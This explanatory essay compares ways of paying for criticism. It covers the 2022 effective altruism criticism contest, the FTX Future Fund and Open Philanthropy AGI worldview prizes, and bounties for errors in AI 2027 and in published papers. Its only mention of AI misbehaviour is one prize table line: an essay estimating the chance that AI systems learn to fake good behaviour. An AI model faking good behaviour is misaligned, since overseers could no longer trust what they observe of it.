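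The judges thought Lin had targeted the points the forecast depends on, and said that if the forecast was misleading, those points might well be why. They liked her plain writing on a hard subject, her openness about what confused her and her suggestions for further research. The review left one judge less convinced that the evolutionary estimate was grounds for expecting transformative AI by 2100, so it passed the contest's own test with at least one person.

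They would have liked more help for people who have to make decisions before anyone has a complete argument. Lin had shown where Cotra's reasoning had gaps, but hadn't discussed how likely it was that small extensions of existing designs would be enough. A funder deciding how to spend money this year needs some estimate of that probability. Still, it is useful to know that a supposed upper bound may not hold, even if the critic has no new one to offer, and a critic who felt obliged to supply one might have made up a number.

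Haydn Belfield won the other large award for work on AI, $5,000. He described how Leo Szilárd, who helped start the American atomic bomb project, and Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans, each came to believe that the United States was in a race it could lose. Belfield feared that well-meaning people in AI would one day convince themselves of the same thing. The judges valued the historical detail but found his recommendations vague.

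### What 170 entries looked like to one judge

Leech read 170 of the submissions, found many repetitive, and described several recurring types. Academics tended to criticise a version of EA about seven years out of date, and some attacked only a 2009 work by the philosopher Peter Singer. Others wanted to split the movement in two, one half for present-day problems and one for the distant future. Many proposals would have made EA more like ordinary charity. Leech saw some merit in them but thought that adopting them all would destroy EA. People also spent a huge amount of time on what the movement should call itself.

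Leech considered one familiar complaint fair. Critics have always said that choosing between causes, such as malaria and AI, depends on delicate philosophical questions, and he thought EA's members seldom acted as though they knew this. He and others planned a public tracker for criticisms, partly to find out which had gone unanswered.

Leech also doubted that a contest could recognise fundamental criticism quickly. In his experience, a deep challenge changes your mind slowly. You notice a problem slightly more the next time it comes up, and after about three years you hold a different view and have forgotten the essay that started it. His example was a 2012 debate between Marxists and the careers charity 80,000 Hours, after which, he said, EA moved closer to its opponents than anyone would have believed. The panel had one month between the deadline and the results. If Leech is right, judging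 entries by how far they changed a judge's mind favours factual corrections and neat technical points, because those can persuade immediately.

Judging by Leech's favourites, the panel followed even that question only loosely when awarding prizes. He said the two entries that most changed his mind were an essay on why aesthetics matter and a warning about the health risks of careless vegan diets. Each won $1,000. A third entry, on how EA groups put off the people they most need to recruit, just missed a prize, though Leech thought it deserved one. He also said that the best criticism was never submitted, because it would have been unseemly for its author to win.

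### Whether the panel preferred comfortable critics

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes often about AI, entered a criticism of the contest itself. He thought EA welcomed objections to its tactics, and usually to its strategy, but not to its basic assumptions. He listed 21 of these assumptions, including utilitarianism, a preference for what can be measured, and the belief that recruiting more people to EA is good.

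He based the charge on a close reading of the rules. He argued that if the organisers cared about whether an entry changed their minds, they should have judged it on that alone and offered the list of virtues as advice. Instead they promised to look out for the virtues while judging. He noticed that most of their explanation of "critical" was a reassurance that entrants needn't disagree with anything. "Important" meant important to the good that EA could do as a movement, which seemed to leave out the possibility that people might do more good outside it. He compared the request for constructive criticism to a boss's refusal to hear about a problem until you have the solution.

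Mowshowitz admitted that the literal wording often didn't support his readings, and some of them are strained. The organisers had said that an entry needn't meet every criterion, and they included the reassurance about disagreement to protect entrants who checked a piece of work and found it sound.

His argument about constructive criticism was stronger. One panelist suspected that the more an entry attacked EA's foundations, the less likely it was to contain clear recommendations, because developing new foundations and practical steps both take a lot of work and few people do both. If so, judges who reward recommendations will unintentionally mark down fundamental criticism. The organisers published what they disliked about each winner, and for eight of the ten top and second prizes, the complaints included vague advice, no proposed alternative or little effect on real decisions. The panel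 clearly cared about this, though those eight entries still won large prizes.

Mowshowitz got an honourable mention and $1,000. The panel liked his list of assumptions but found the piece long and convoluted, and said it gave people in EA few recommendations they could act on, much as he had predicted. Many panelists also disagreed with his claims about criticism. The usual conflict-of-interest rule couldn't work because none of them could be neutral about an attack on their own contest, though at least one stood aside. Leech counted the post among the best of those he disagreed with.

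Another judge, who described their views as leftist and non-consequentialist, basically agreed with him. This judge thought important kinds of criticism were missing, especially well-informed criticism from the left, and would have framed the contest differently. Michael Nielsen, who had won $5,000 for his critique of the movement, suggested appointing a second panel of people strongly opposed to EA to see whether it would pick different winners, and the judge was attracted to this idea. Even so, the judge came away from the contest more optimistic about the format than before.

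Some readers had raised the same problem in June. One asked why there were no judges from outside EA, and another predicted that the panel would pay people to repeat the movement's opinions back to it. The organisers answered that insiders could show that EA's big institutions were taking part, and that people who know an area well are best able to recognise an underrated criticism of it. One panelist argued that what matters is how often a judge changes their mind for a good argument, wherever it comes from. That standard is sensible, but entrants can't check whether a judge meets it.

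How far the results support the objection depends on what counts as criticism of EA. A later critic found that only four of the 31 winners might make a committed member think less of the movement. By that measure, the contest mostly paid for improvements to EA's work. But the measure excludes Lukas Gloor's entry, which won $20,000 for proposing a different way to think about the ethics of future people. His approach would relieve individuals of much of the obligation that EA's arguments place on them. The measure also excludes an honourable mention for an argument against the theory of rational choice that much of EA relies on. The panel was plainly willing to reward attacks on the movement's philosophy and on the organisations that employed some of its members, but criticism of the movement's money was a harder test of that willingness.

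### The funder that nobody examined

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, six weeks after the organisers announced the winners. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was EA's best-known donor, and a jury convicted him of fraud the following year. People immediately asked how a contest with 341 entries had missed the movement's biggest problem, particularly since he had funded the contest.

One entrant, writing as Sven Rone, had come close. *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest* argued that relying on very rich donors gave EA a reason to adopt views that suited them. Its main example was Bankman-Fried, who funded EA causes while receiving very favourable coverage from 80,000 Hours. Rone said the movement hadn't recognised such conflicts and urged readers to be sceptical wherever they might arise.

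The essay won no prize. After the results came out, a judge hesitantly listed it among the entries that deserved attention. The judge disagreed with parts of it, but thought that depending on a few large donors was an important risk that others on the forum didn't seem to have raised. Another reader, writing while FTX was still buying other companies, wondered why effective altruists had shown so little curiosity about where Bankman-Fried's wealth came from.

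Rone wrote about influence and favourable publicity and didn't predict the fraud, and a prize wouldn't have exposed what was happening inside FTX. One panelist pointed out that professional investors with their own money at stake missed it too. It would be unfair to expect part-time judges to have done better. After the collapse, someone suggested finding an entrant who had warned about FTX and giving them a prize. Another reader objected to rewarding a post just for mentioning the company, however accurate the post was.

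It's more reasonable to ask whether the panel undervalued the essay because of who was paying. The published record can't settle this, because the organisers released no scores and the judge who highlighted the essay gave ordinary reasons for doubting it. But the panel was in the position Rone described, handing out Bankman-Fried's money while assessing an argument that his money distorted the movement's judgement. The recusal rule covered panelists who belonged to an organisation under criticism. There was no such rule for criticism of the contest's funder, and a strict one would have left nobody to read the essay. An organiser could avoid the problem by sending any criticism of the funder to a judge with no connection to the movement.

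Rone's essay found more readers after the collapse. *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* (Carmichael, 2023) cited it alongside articles in The Economist and The New Republic.

Some people drew a harsher conclusion about contests in general. One commenter argued that this one could never have found EA's real problems, because clever people had been criticising the movement for years and its members already had reasons for rejecting the criticisms. At best, he thought, $100,000 might buy clearer write-ups of criticisms the community already knew how to accept but hadn't acted on. This describes Bates's work on GiveWell quite well, but it fits Lin's less well because her objection to the evolutionary ceiling changed at least one judge's view of a forecast that many people relied on.

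The panelist who defended the contest thought that several people had noticed the danger from FTX, in entries and elsewhere. In the panelist's view, EA lacked a way to turn a warning into action, because members could only raise an issue and then trust the leadership to handle it. A prize doesn't solve that problem, though the organisers had planned to meet the winners and discuss how to put their work into practice. Sempere won $1,000 for a private critique, which he had sent directly to the organisation concerned. The organisers encouraged him to report within a year on how it had responded, or to publish the critique if it had ignored his main claims. That gave the organisation a deadline, which the targets of the other winning entries did not have.

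### The payments, and why there was no second contest

The organisers told winners that they would be in touch by 8 October about collecting their prizes. There seems to be no public record of whether everyone was paid before FTX failed in November. Under the rules, the prizes were to come through the FTX Future Fund's regranting programme, and the EA Forum accepted no liability for them, so a winner who was still unpaid may have had nobody else to ask for the money.

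Those who had been paid had to worry about whether they could keep the money. Open Philanthropy's managing counsel warned that the bankruptcy could affect anyone who had received money from one of the bankrupt FTX companies since about 11 August 2022, according to the Manifold prediction market *Conditional on having received grant money (after Aug 11, 2022)*. The market later resolved yes, which means at least one grant recipient had to deal with a demand to return money. The market was not specifically about the contest, but the organisers chose the winners after August, so any prize paid directly by one of those companies fell within the period. If an intermediary paid the winners, the legal position would have been more complicated.

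There was no second contest. As of December 2024, the EA Forum's *Criticism and Red Teaming Contest* page, which collects posts about the contest, listed no later edition. *Prizes for EA Red Teaming*, a post by a forum user, described the first contest as an effective way to get helpful criticism and asked whether there would be more prizes. The user understood that the contest had ended because FTX was paying for it. That is the obvious explanation, but the organisers don't appear to have given a reason themselves.

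The organisers don't appear to have published a review of the contest's effects, although readers had asked for one. Under the original announcement, one commenter suggested asking the largest EA organisations whether they had changed anything, and asking the winners whether anyone had dealt with their concerns. Otherwise, the commenter wrote, the contest might look in hindsight like "kabuki theater". GiveWell replied publicly to its critics, and in September 2022 it opened its own contest for criticism of its cost estimates. It also accepted entries from the EA contest, and its staff could act on what they read.

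## Prizes for changing a funder's mind about AI risk

Like GiveWell, two grant-makers invited challenges to their own reasoning, in their case about AI. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for an essay that changed its estimates, but FTX collapsed before anyone could win. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, then ran a similar contest with smaller prizes and awarded a total of $225,000 to six entries.

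Both contests were about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Future Fund defined it as AI that would transform the economy as much as programs that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. Open Philanthropy's definition was similar.

### The price of a changed probability

Beckstead and colleagues published three probabilities, which they described as fair betting odds, and offered money to anyone who moved them far enough.

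| Claim | Fund's estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and goes extinct or loses much of its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by the start of 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by the start of 2100 | 60% | 30% | No such prize |

The fund also offered $200,000 for an essay that became the standard statement of the case on one of these questions, and the same for the standard critique of the fund's position. If nobody won a large prize, the fund would still pay $50,000 for each of the three most informative analyses and $15,000 for each of at least three more, a total of at least $195,000.

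Paying for belief change is appealing because the funder buys what it needs. An essay can be original, well written and accurate without affecting a single grant. The Future Fund also wanted to test the common complaint that experts could easily explain what was wrong with speculation about AI but couldn't be bothered. It offered $1.5 million, for which most experts would probably find the time.

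Someone who thought the fund was too relaxed about AI risk needed much stronger evidence to win $1.5 million than someone who thought it was alarmist. The fund's starting probability of 15% is odds of about 0.18 to 1. An essay could win that prize by bringing the probability down to 3%, which means dividing the odds by about 5.7, or up to 75%, which means multiplying them by 17.

Nuño Sempere, commenting on the announcement, objected to the thresholds. If two essays each moved the fund halfway to a threshold, perhaps neither would win, or only the second, though the rules let the fund split a prize between them at its discretion. An author with evidence on both sides would also have a reason to leave out the evidence on one side. Sempere suggested paying a fixed amount per bit of information, where one bit is enough evidence to double or halve the odds.

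Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that small changes in a funder's beliefs are worth much less than this implies. Suppose a funder has $300 million and thinks AGI is equally likely to come early or late, so it spends half its money preparing for each. If an essay persuades the funder that the chance of an early arrival is 51%, it moves 1% of its budget, and the new use is only slightly better than the old one. If the essay had persuaded the funder that the chance was 60%, the funder would have moved ten times as much money, and each dollar moved would have gained about ten times as much.

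The value of a change therefore grows roughly with its square. If every doubling of spending on a scenario does the same amount of good, a shift of *d* in the probability is worth about as much as enlarging the budget by a fraction

2*d*²

A shift of one percentage point (*d* = 0.01) is worth 0.02% of $300 million, or $60,000. A ten-point shift is worth 2%, or $6 million. This hundredfold difference supports the fund's decision to save most of its money for large changes. Sempere accepted that large changes might be worth far more, but thought that rewarding information would be harder to game than rewarding changed minds. As a compromise, Cotton-Barratt suggested setting the total prize money by the total change, then dividing it according to how much each essay had contributed.

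### A judge who saves money by disagreeing

The probabilities were the personal estimates of Nick Beckstead, who led the fund. Suppose an essay had persuaded him that the risk of catastrophe was 2%. If he said so, the fund would owe $1.5 million. If he said 4%, it could pay as little as $500,000, and nobody could prove that he believed otherwise. The fund would benefit from the essay either way, because he would already have read it.

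The fund was probably more tempted to reject a good argument to avoid embarrassment than to save money. A funder that has just learned it is about to waste hundreds of millions of dollars can afford $1.5 million, and the fund needed a reputation for paying if it wanted to run more prizes. Beckstead and colleagues conceded that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions on AI would admit it was a mistake.

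As a check on its own judgment, the fund would have a panel of superforecasters, chosen by a forecasting company called Good Judgment Inc. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused one of the largest prizes, the fund would pay that entrant at least $200,000, though only once per question. For the smaller prizes, it would follow the panel's recommendation. The panel could therefore make the fund pay, but the fund could still have saved up to $1.3 million by refusing to admit a change of mind that would have earned a $1.5 million prize. The fund also acknowledged that superforecasters have proved themselves only on shorter-term questions.

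The panel would see only entries that had received many votes or a nomination. One commenter noted that half the winners of a recent Open Philanthropy essay contest had attracted almost no attention on the forum. Those essays won because the judges had promised to read every entry. The Future Fund made no such promise, and said it wouldn't explain why it had ignored an entry.

### Arguing without knowing what would persuade

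Beckstead asked readers to predict why the contest might fail. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that he didn't know which points the fund's estimates depended on. He had started to write a case for a higher risk, but thought that he and Beckstead had probably read the same arguments, so some other belief must explain their disagreement. Beckstead referred him to a report by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy and said he would probably change his mind if someone showed that the probabilities of the report's premises were badly wrong.

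The blogger nostalgebraist had a more serious doubt. Open Philanthropy had already commissioned outside experts to review several reports the fund relied on, and some of the reviews were highly critical. The economist Dietrich Vollrath put the chance of explosive economic growth at about zero. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder, nevertheless wrote that his main thesis had survived and that he now believed it more strongly. Tom Davidson, who had written two of the reports, replied that he had answered every review publicly and that the reviews were more favorable than the quotations suggested. He may have been right, but an expert deciding whether to spend weeks on an essay would still want an example of a critic who had changed the funder's mind.

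The fund had also said that it might be focusing on the wrong parts of the problem, but it offered no large prize for proving this. Michael Dickens pointed out that if reducing the risk from AI cost ten times what the fund believed, its grants would lose about as much of their value as if the risk were 1.5% instead of 15%. He thought the higher cost would be much easier to establish, but it wouldn't change any of the three probabilities. Beckstead replied that the fund had wanted to start with something it could judge fairly cleanly.

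### How it ended

The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, six weeks before the contest's deadline (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). Beckstead, writing in a personal capacity, then told entrants that payment was very unlikely. The contest therefore never tested whether a funder would admit to changing its mind if doing so cost it $1.5 million.

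The Future Fund Worldview Prize did get people to write. The essays listed on its AI Alignment Forum page include Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. Another entrant, porby, had a part-time grant for AI safety work but wrote the entry in time that would otherwise have gone to unrelated business. Porby said the essay would almost certainly not exist without the prize money. When a later prize was offered, porby was tempted to keep some findings secret so that the entry would look more original. Porby published them anyway, but other people may have withheld theirs.

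### Open Philanthropy takes over

Eleven days after the resignations, Schukraft (2022) promised a replacement contest in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Open Philanthropy later confirmed that it would accept anything published since the day the Future Fund's contest opened. The new deadline of 31 May 2023 gave people more than eight months instead of three. One commenter on the first contest had warned that three months would suit only those who already had a counterargument in mind.

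Open Philanthropy asked for essays on the chance that AGI would arrive by 2043, and on the chance that losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe if it arrived by 2070. It offered two prizes of $50,000, two of $37,500 and two of $25,000. Judges gave each essay two marks out of ten, one for changing their beliefs (67% of the total) and one for clarifying the underlying concepts (33%).

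The foundation had fixed the total in advance, so it would pay $225,000 whether or not anyone persuaded it. That removed the financial reason to deny being persuaded. But even an essay that changed everything the foundation believed about AI could earn no more than $50,000.

The judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and about 5% to 50% on the second. A convincing argument for 25% would have raised some judges' estimates and lowered others', and could have scored well with both groups. The foundation kept the judges' names secret so that entrants wouldn't write to suit one person's opinions, as they might have done with Beckstead's.

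It received 135 entries, so about 4% won, compared with 9% in the EA criticism contest.

| Prize | Winner | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets do not expect AGI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution gives no reason to expect AI to leap suddenly beyond our control |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI systems have less than a 1% chance of learning by default to fake good behaviour |
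| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Comparable past events can supply a starting estimate of the risk |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that learns by imitating people is probably not a threat to human survival |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Forecasts look less alarming once you account properly for uncertainty |

Freitas-Groff had mentioned his project in a comment on the day the Future Fund announced its prize, so the second contest rewarded some of the work begun around the time of the first. Bates had earlier won $25,000 for his work on GiveWell's spreadsheet. Good Ventures, the foundation's main funder, lists the $225,000 award under August 2023 in its record *AI Worldviews Contest Winners*.

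### Who judged

The announcement said that the judges were Open Philanthropy employees, some from its long-term future team and some from its global health team. Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* (2023) also allowed contractors to judge. Jason Schukraft, a research fellow at the foundation, ran the contest and counted himself among the judges. The foundation mentioned no separate fee, so judging was almost certainly part of its staff's salaried work, which is one alternative to paying outsiders.

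The rules allowed up to two readers per essay in the first round, four in the second and eight for each finalist. If all 135 essays had reached the second round and 24 the final, there would have been at most 1,002 readings. At the half hour per reading and $60 an hour assumed earlier, these would have cost about $30,000, or 13% of the prize money. Half an hour is a short time to judge an essay of up to 5,000 words, the length the foundation preferred.

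The philosopher David Thorstad asked for a broader judging panel in the comments on *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023). He said that a foundation offering a scientific prize would normally appoint one or two of its own people and fill the other places with leading experts. He expected this contest to reinforce what the panel already believed, as like-minded groups tend to do. Schukraft shared the worry and admitted that his colleagues might miss an excellent point from someone who argued in a very different way. They had considered outside judges but decided that an outsider would find it harder to represent the foundation's point of view.

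Several readers agreed with Schukraft, saying that an outsider's opinion was irrelevant if the foundation wanted to know what would change its plans. Thorstad replied that a bad argument can persuade Open Philanthropy, and that the foundation should want good ones. Both aims are reasonable, and an organiser could serve both by letting outsiders choose some of the finalists and leaving the final decision to staff. The Future Fund had at least planned an outside check, while its successor had none.

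The rules also disqualified any entry that disparaged the sponsor or injured its reputation, which was odd for a contest that wanted criticism. This was probably standard legal wording, and there is no public sign that anyone used it against an entrant. But a critic who thought the foundation had been reckless with its money could reasonably have wondered how plainly they could say so.

### Two challenges to the foundation

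Halperin, Mazlish and Chow based their argument on interest rates. If investors expected AGI to make them much richer soon, or to kill them, they'd have less reason to save for the future, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract their money. Long-term rates showed no sign of this. So either the markets were wrong about AI or AGI was not close. Judges who saw a 45% chance of AGI by 2043 had to explain why so many people with money at stake disagreed.

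Many readers were surprised that this essay won. Zvi Mowshowitz had already published a rebuttal, which he still stood by. Daniel Eth thought investors obviously weren't expecting AGI, since they hardly ever mentioned it. Ted Sanders, another entrant, defended the essay as real though weak evidence, because investors lose money when they are wrong.

Matthew Barnett raised a more damaging objection. He argued that news of AGI might make people more eager to invest, perhaps because they hoped to live longer or feared missing out on enormous wealth, and that this would push interest rates down. Halperin and his co-authors had allowed that markets might be mistaken, but their argument depends on knowing which way rates would move if markets were right.

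Bates questioned how people combine forecasts. He divided an AI catastrophe into stages, took survey estimates of the probability of each stage, and combined them using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives a few very high estimates less influence than an ordinary average. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 50%, the ordinary average is 25.5%, but Bates's method gives about 9%. In the comments on the results, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that Bates should have used the ordinary average, which came to 9.7% on his data.

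Jaime Sevilla defended the geometric mean, saying it had the best record on complex events, but objected for a different reason that Bates had treated the estimates for each stage as unrelated. Imagine that one forecaster gives two stages a 90% chance each and another gives them 10% each. Multiplying each person's estimates gives 81% and 1%, which average 41%. If you instead average all four pairings of a first-stage estimate with a second-stage estimate, you get 25%. People who are pessimistic about one stage are often pessimistic about the next, so mixing their answers makes the danger look smaller than the forecasters believe it is.

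The contest had no formal process for considering these objections. When Open Philanthropy first announced its plans, Cohen had suggested that reviewers send their comments to the authors and let them reply before the final decision, but the published procedure did not include this step. Mowshowitz said he had never thought to enter his rebuttal, and regretted not doing so once the piece it rebutted had won.

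### Prizes for essays that changed little

In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) warned that the judges didn't endorse everything in the winning essays, and that another panel could reasonably have chosen different ones. When a reader asked how much the foundation had changed its mind, he replied that the entries had not changed the judges' views "a ton".

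Well-informed judges should seldom expect a large change in their beliefs, so that result need not mean the contest failed, even though it gave two-thirds of the marks for changing beliefs. If the judges could predict that the next 135 essays would cut their estimate from 20% to 10%, they should already have lowered it. A small change can also be worth paying for. In the example of the $300 million budget, a shift of two percentage points is worth about $240,000, slightly more than the six prizes cost.

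A panel unwilling to change its mind would have reported the same thing. Open Philanthropy published its judges' estimates before the contest but not after it, though an anonymous list of each judge's estimates before and after would have taken almost no effort. Another reader asked whether any essay had changed a judge's mind in one of the ways the announcement described, and got no answer in that discussion. The foundation also didn't say which arguments in each essay the judges had found useful. Mowshowitz feared that people would therefore waste the opportunity, and Stein-Perlman worried that they would treat the prizes as a recommendation despite the warnings.

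The foundation's other award that day is stronger evidence against the contest format. It gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on a tournament in which forecasters and experts estimated the chances of various catastrophes and tried to persuade one another. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to the foundation's view of AI, so by the foundation's own account an organised research project had done better than any of the 135 essays. The report wasn't a contest entry, and the tournament had finished before Open Philanthropy announced the contest. The foundation hadn't paid for the tournament either, although it had since recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later work.

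## Payment for each error found: AI 2027 and the ERROR project

An organiser who offers a bounty for each error can settle each claim as it arrives, whereas Open Philanthropy had to compare 135 essays before it could pay anyone. The critic can also predict her reward. If she finds three mistakes at $100 each, she earns $300 however many other people are looking. In a contest with a single $1,000 prize and 20 equally good entrants, the same work would most likely earn her nothing, and $50 on average.

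She also has less reason to hurry, or to hold back findings as porby was tempted to do, unless the organiser pays only the first person to report each flaw.

A bounty is harder to run than a contest in one way, because every claim can turn into an argument. A contest judge who half agrees with a point can give it 5 out of 10, but a bounty organiser has to accept or reject it. The organiser may then have to decide whether one wrong formula that spoils three graphs counts as one error or four. A flat rate also pays as much for a misprint as for a mistake that overturns the conclusion, and misprints are much quicker to find. The AI Futures Project and ERROR both pay more for serious errors, but they disagree about who should judge how serious an error is.

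### What the AI Futures Project offered

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which an American company builds an AI that can do all the company's programming, uses it to speed up research, and has superintelligent AI within about a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the project. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, was one of the main developers of the model used to estimate the dates.

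Besides paying $100 per error, the AI Futures Project offered at least $250 to any critic who changed the authors' minds about a forecast important enough that they would have written a substantially different scenario. It also offered $2,500 for a rival scenario, which didn't have to identify a mistake. Anyone who disagreed with a forecast could offer a bet.

Within a few weeks the AI Futures Project had confirmed two bets, which it described in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. Diego Basch bet the project $100 at even odds that no AI would reach its "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet $800 to win $100 that AI 2027 would turn out less accurate than a forecast Kokotajlo had written in 2021. Named judges from outside the project will decide both bets. A bet suits a disagreement that nobody can settle yet, but the critic has to risk money and wait years for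 the answer. Most of the bets offered were essentially about whether AI progress would explode in 2027 or 2028, and the project didn't want to bet on that repeatedly.

The authors themselves decided what counted as an error for the bounties. They have named two people they paid for criticism, titotal and Peter Johnson, who received $500 each. They don't appear to have published the number of claims or the total paid. titotal also entered a rival scenario, "Slopworld", in a contest the project ran. The authors praised it but mentioned no prize.

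### An AI that starts with a nanosecond

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, published a critique of the timeline model in June 2025. It was almost as long as the authors' own account of the model.

The model forecasts when a company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. Its simpler version extends a trend measured by METR, a research organisation that rates AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. In early 2025 the best system could do 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability. The authors expected this figure, known as the time horizon, to double in about four and a half months. They also gave a 45% chance to faster growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

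titotal pointed out what happens when you add those doublings up:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

However many doublings are needed, they all fit into 45 months, after which the AI can do tasks of any length. That date doesn't depend on the starting point, so an AI that could manage only a nanosecond of work in 2025 would reach this stage on the same day as one that could manage an hour.

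Peter Johnson had already made this objection on Reddit, where he said that even a sloth with an abacus would reach advanced AI within a few years. When he changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, but the median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, moved to 2035.

The authors first admitted that they had built this part in a "quick-and-dirty way" but defended the result. About six months after the critique, the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gave a fuller answer. It argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because doublings get easier only as AI becomes more capable. It conceded that the original argument for faster growth was underdeveloped. After working on that argument further, the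 authors decided that 45% had been too low.

Their answer deals with the nanosecond, but the choice of curve still depends mostly on judgement. titotal had fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data that matched it about equally well. By 2030, one reached infinity and the other gave a horizon of a few months. The authors agreed that many different curves fit the data and said they liked this part of the critique. It would be hard to claim $100 for it, though, because nobody had made a particular mistake.

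### A bug worth nine months

titotal's most consequential point came from running the model backwards. The authors assumed that AI would speed up AI research, by a factor of about 1.1 at the start of the forecast and about 8.5 by the time a superhuman coder arrived. Extended back to 2022, the code gave a factor of about 0.6, which would mean that researchers had worked more slowly with AI tools than they would have without any. One of the model's own authors had estimated that the tools made progress 3% to 30% faster in those years.

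titotal blamed the equation. The authors traced the problem to a slip in how they had coded it. They had meant to interpolate the extra speed that AI provides, which is the factor minus one, but the code interpolated the whole factor. Halfway through the forecast, the two methods give

- in the published code: √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06
- as intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

The published model therefore had AI research going much too fast in the middle years. Fixing this one bug pushed back the model's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder by nine months. Lifland took responsibility and said someone should have caught it.

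titotal also objected to a graph on the AI 2027 website, which the authors had shared on social media when new results seemed to support their forecast. The curve on it didn't come from the model. Lifland had drawn it as a rough illustration and ran out of time to replace it. The authors apologised, relabelled the graph and added real output from the model. Months later they found another bug in the original curve themselves. They still thought titotal had exaggerated the problem, because the model's real curve started lower, so the new results would have looked like stronger support for it.

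The authors answered the smaller criticisms one by one. These are some of them:

| Criticism | Authors' answer | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
| They had cited shorter delays before companies release models as a sign of accelerating progress, but shorter delays make progress look faster than it is | Accepted | Dropped the argument |
| They fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skill, and then the simulation never used it | Partly accepted: the curve had informed their estimates | Clarified the text, then left RE-Bench out of the next model |
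| Growth in the "exponential" case is faster than exponential once AI speeds up research | Accepted that this could confuse readers | Added a qualification |
| The starting horizon should be a range | Plausible, but would make little difference | Nothing reported |
| The forecast looked more rigorous than it was | Mostly rejected | Added a warning that it relies on intuitive judgement |

titotal made a mistake too, wrongly accusing the authors of leaving a parameter out of their write-up, and withdrew the claim when they pointed this out. Lifland had even checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it.

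The AI Futures Project released the replacement model on 31 December 2025. Its simulation begins in 2012, so anyone can now compare the simulated early years with what happened, which is the test that exposed the bug.

### What the $500 paid for

Lifland promised titotal the $500 in his first reply, on 19 June. He listed three mistakes: the graph, the argument about release delays, and RE-Bench forecasts that didn't fit the trend in time horizons. At $100 each, these would have earned $300, so he was either counting something else or paying above the advertised rate. He hadn't yet looked closely at the section on research speed, which led to the nine-month correction, and said that the speed-up seemed reasonable to him. He had therefore set the payment before he knew about the most valuable criticism, and the authors' later response still gives the amount as $500.

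An organiser could avoid this by paying a first instalment for the errors it accepts immediately and reviewing the sum after checking the rest. Lifland edited his reply to say that the corrections might move the median significantly after all, but the AI Futures Project doesn't seem to have changed the payment.

The corrections prompted by titotal and Johnson, and a few small ones of the authors' own, moved the median in the simpler version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The project paid the two critics $1,000 in total, while Open Philanthropy spent $225,000 on six essays that hardly changed its judges' views.

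That comparison is too favorable to the bounty. It's easier to find a bug in a few hundred lines of public code than a mistake in what a foundation's staff believe, and people can change a model without changing their minds. When AI 2027 came out, Lifland's overall estimate was already 2030, because he thought the things his model left out would mostly cause delays. The correction brought the model closer to his estimate, so he could accept it without giving up anything he believed, which not every author who receives a correction can do.

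The bounty may not have prompted titotal's critique of AI 2027. titotal wrote it in spare time because, by titotal's account, AI 2027 kept spreading, including through a video with millions of views. If the work took 50 hours, $500 comes to $10 an hour. People who care that much about a forecast will often check it for free, so the money may matter more as a sign that the authors want to hear from them.

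Both critics also got the full $500, though their work overlapped. titotal credited Johnson with inspiring a closer look at the curve. In a contest they would have been competing, which would have given Johnson a reason not to post his findings on Reddit.

Judging the critique probably cost more than paying for it. For their full response, the authors fixed and reran the model, collected six people's estimates of past research speeds, and answered dozens of points. Even 40 hours of this work, at the $60 an hour assumed earlier, would have cost $2,400. They would have needed to do much of it anyway to improve the model, but an organiser less interested in the answers might not have bothered.

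### ERROR pays a fee first

Someone who checked the AI 2027 model for two weeks and found nothing wrong would have earned nothing under the bounty, but ERROR pays reviewers even if they find no errors. Malte Elson, who runs ERROR with Ian Hussey in Bern and Ruben Arslan in Leipzig, wrote in an essay excerpted in Slashdot's *Pay researchers to spot errors in published papers* that the base rate was up to 1,000 Swiss francs (about $1,100) per paper.

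The bonus rises with the seriousness of the error, up to 2,500 francs if it leads to something like a major correction or a retraction, according to Science Surf's *A bug bounty program in science*. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Cash reward for finding errors in influential articles* gives a different account of the lower end of the scale, with $285 for a reviewer who finds nothing and more than $1,000 for one who finds significant errors. In both accounts, reviewers are paid whatever they find and can earn several times as much by finding a serious flaw.

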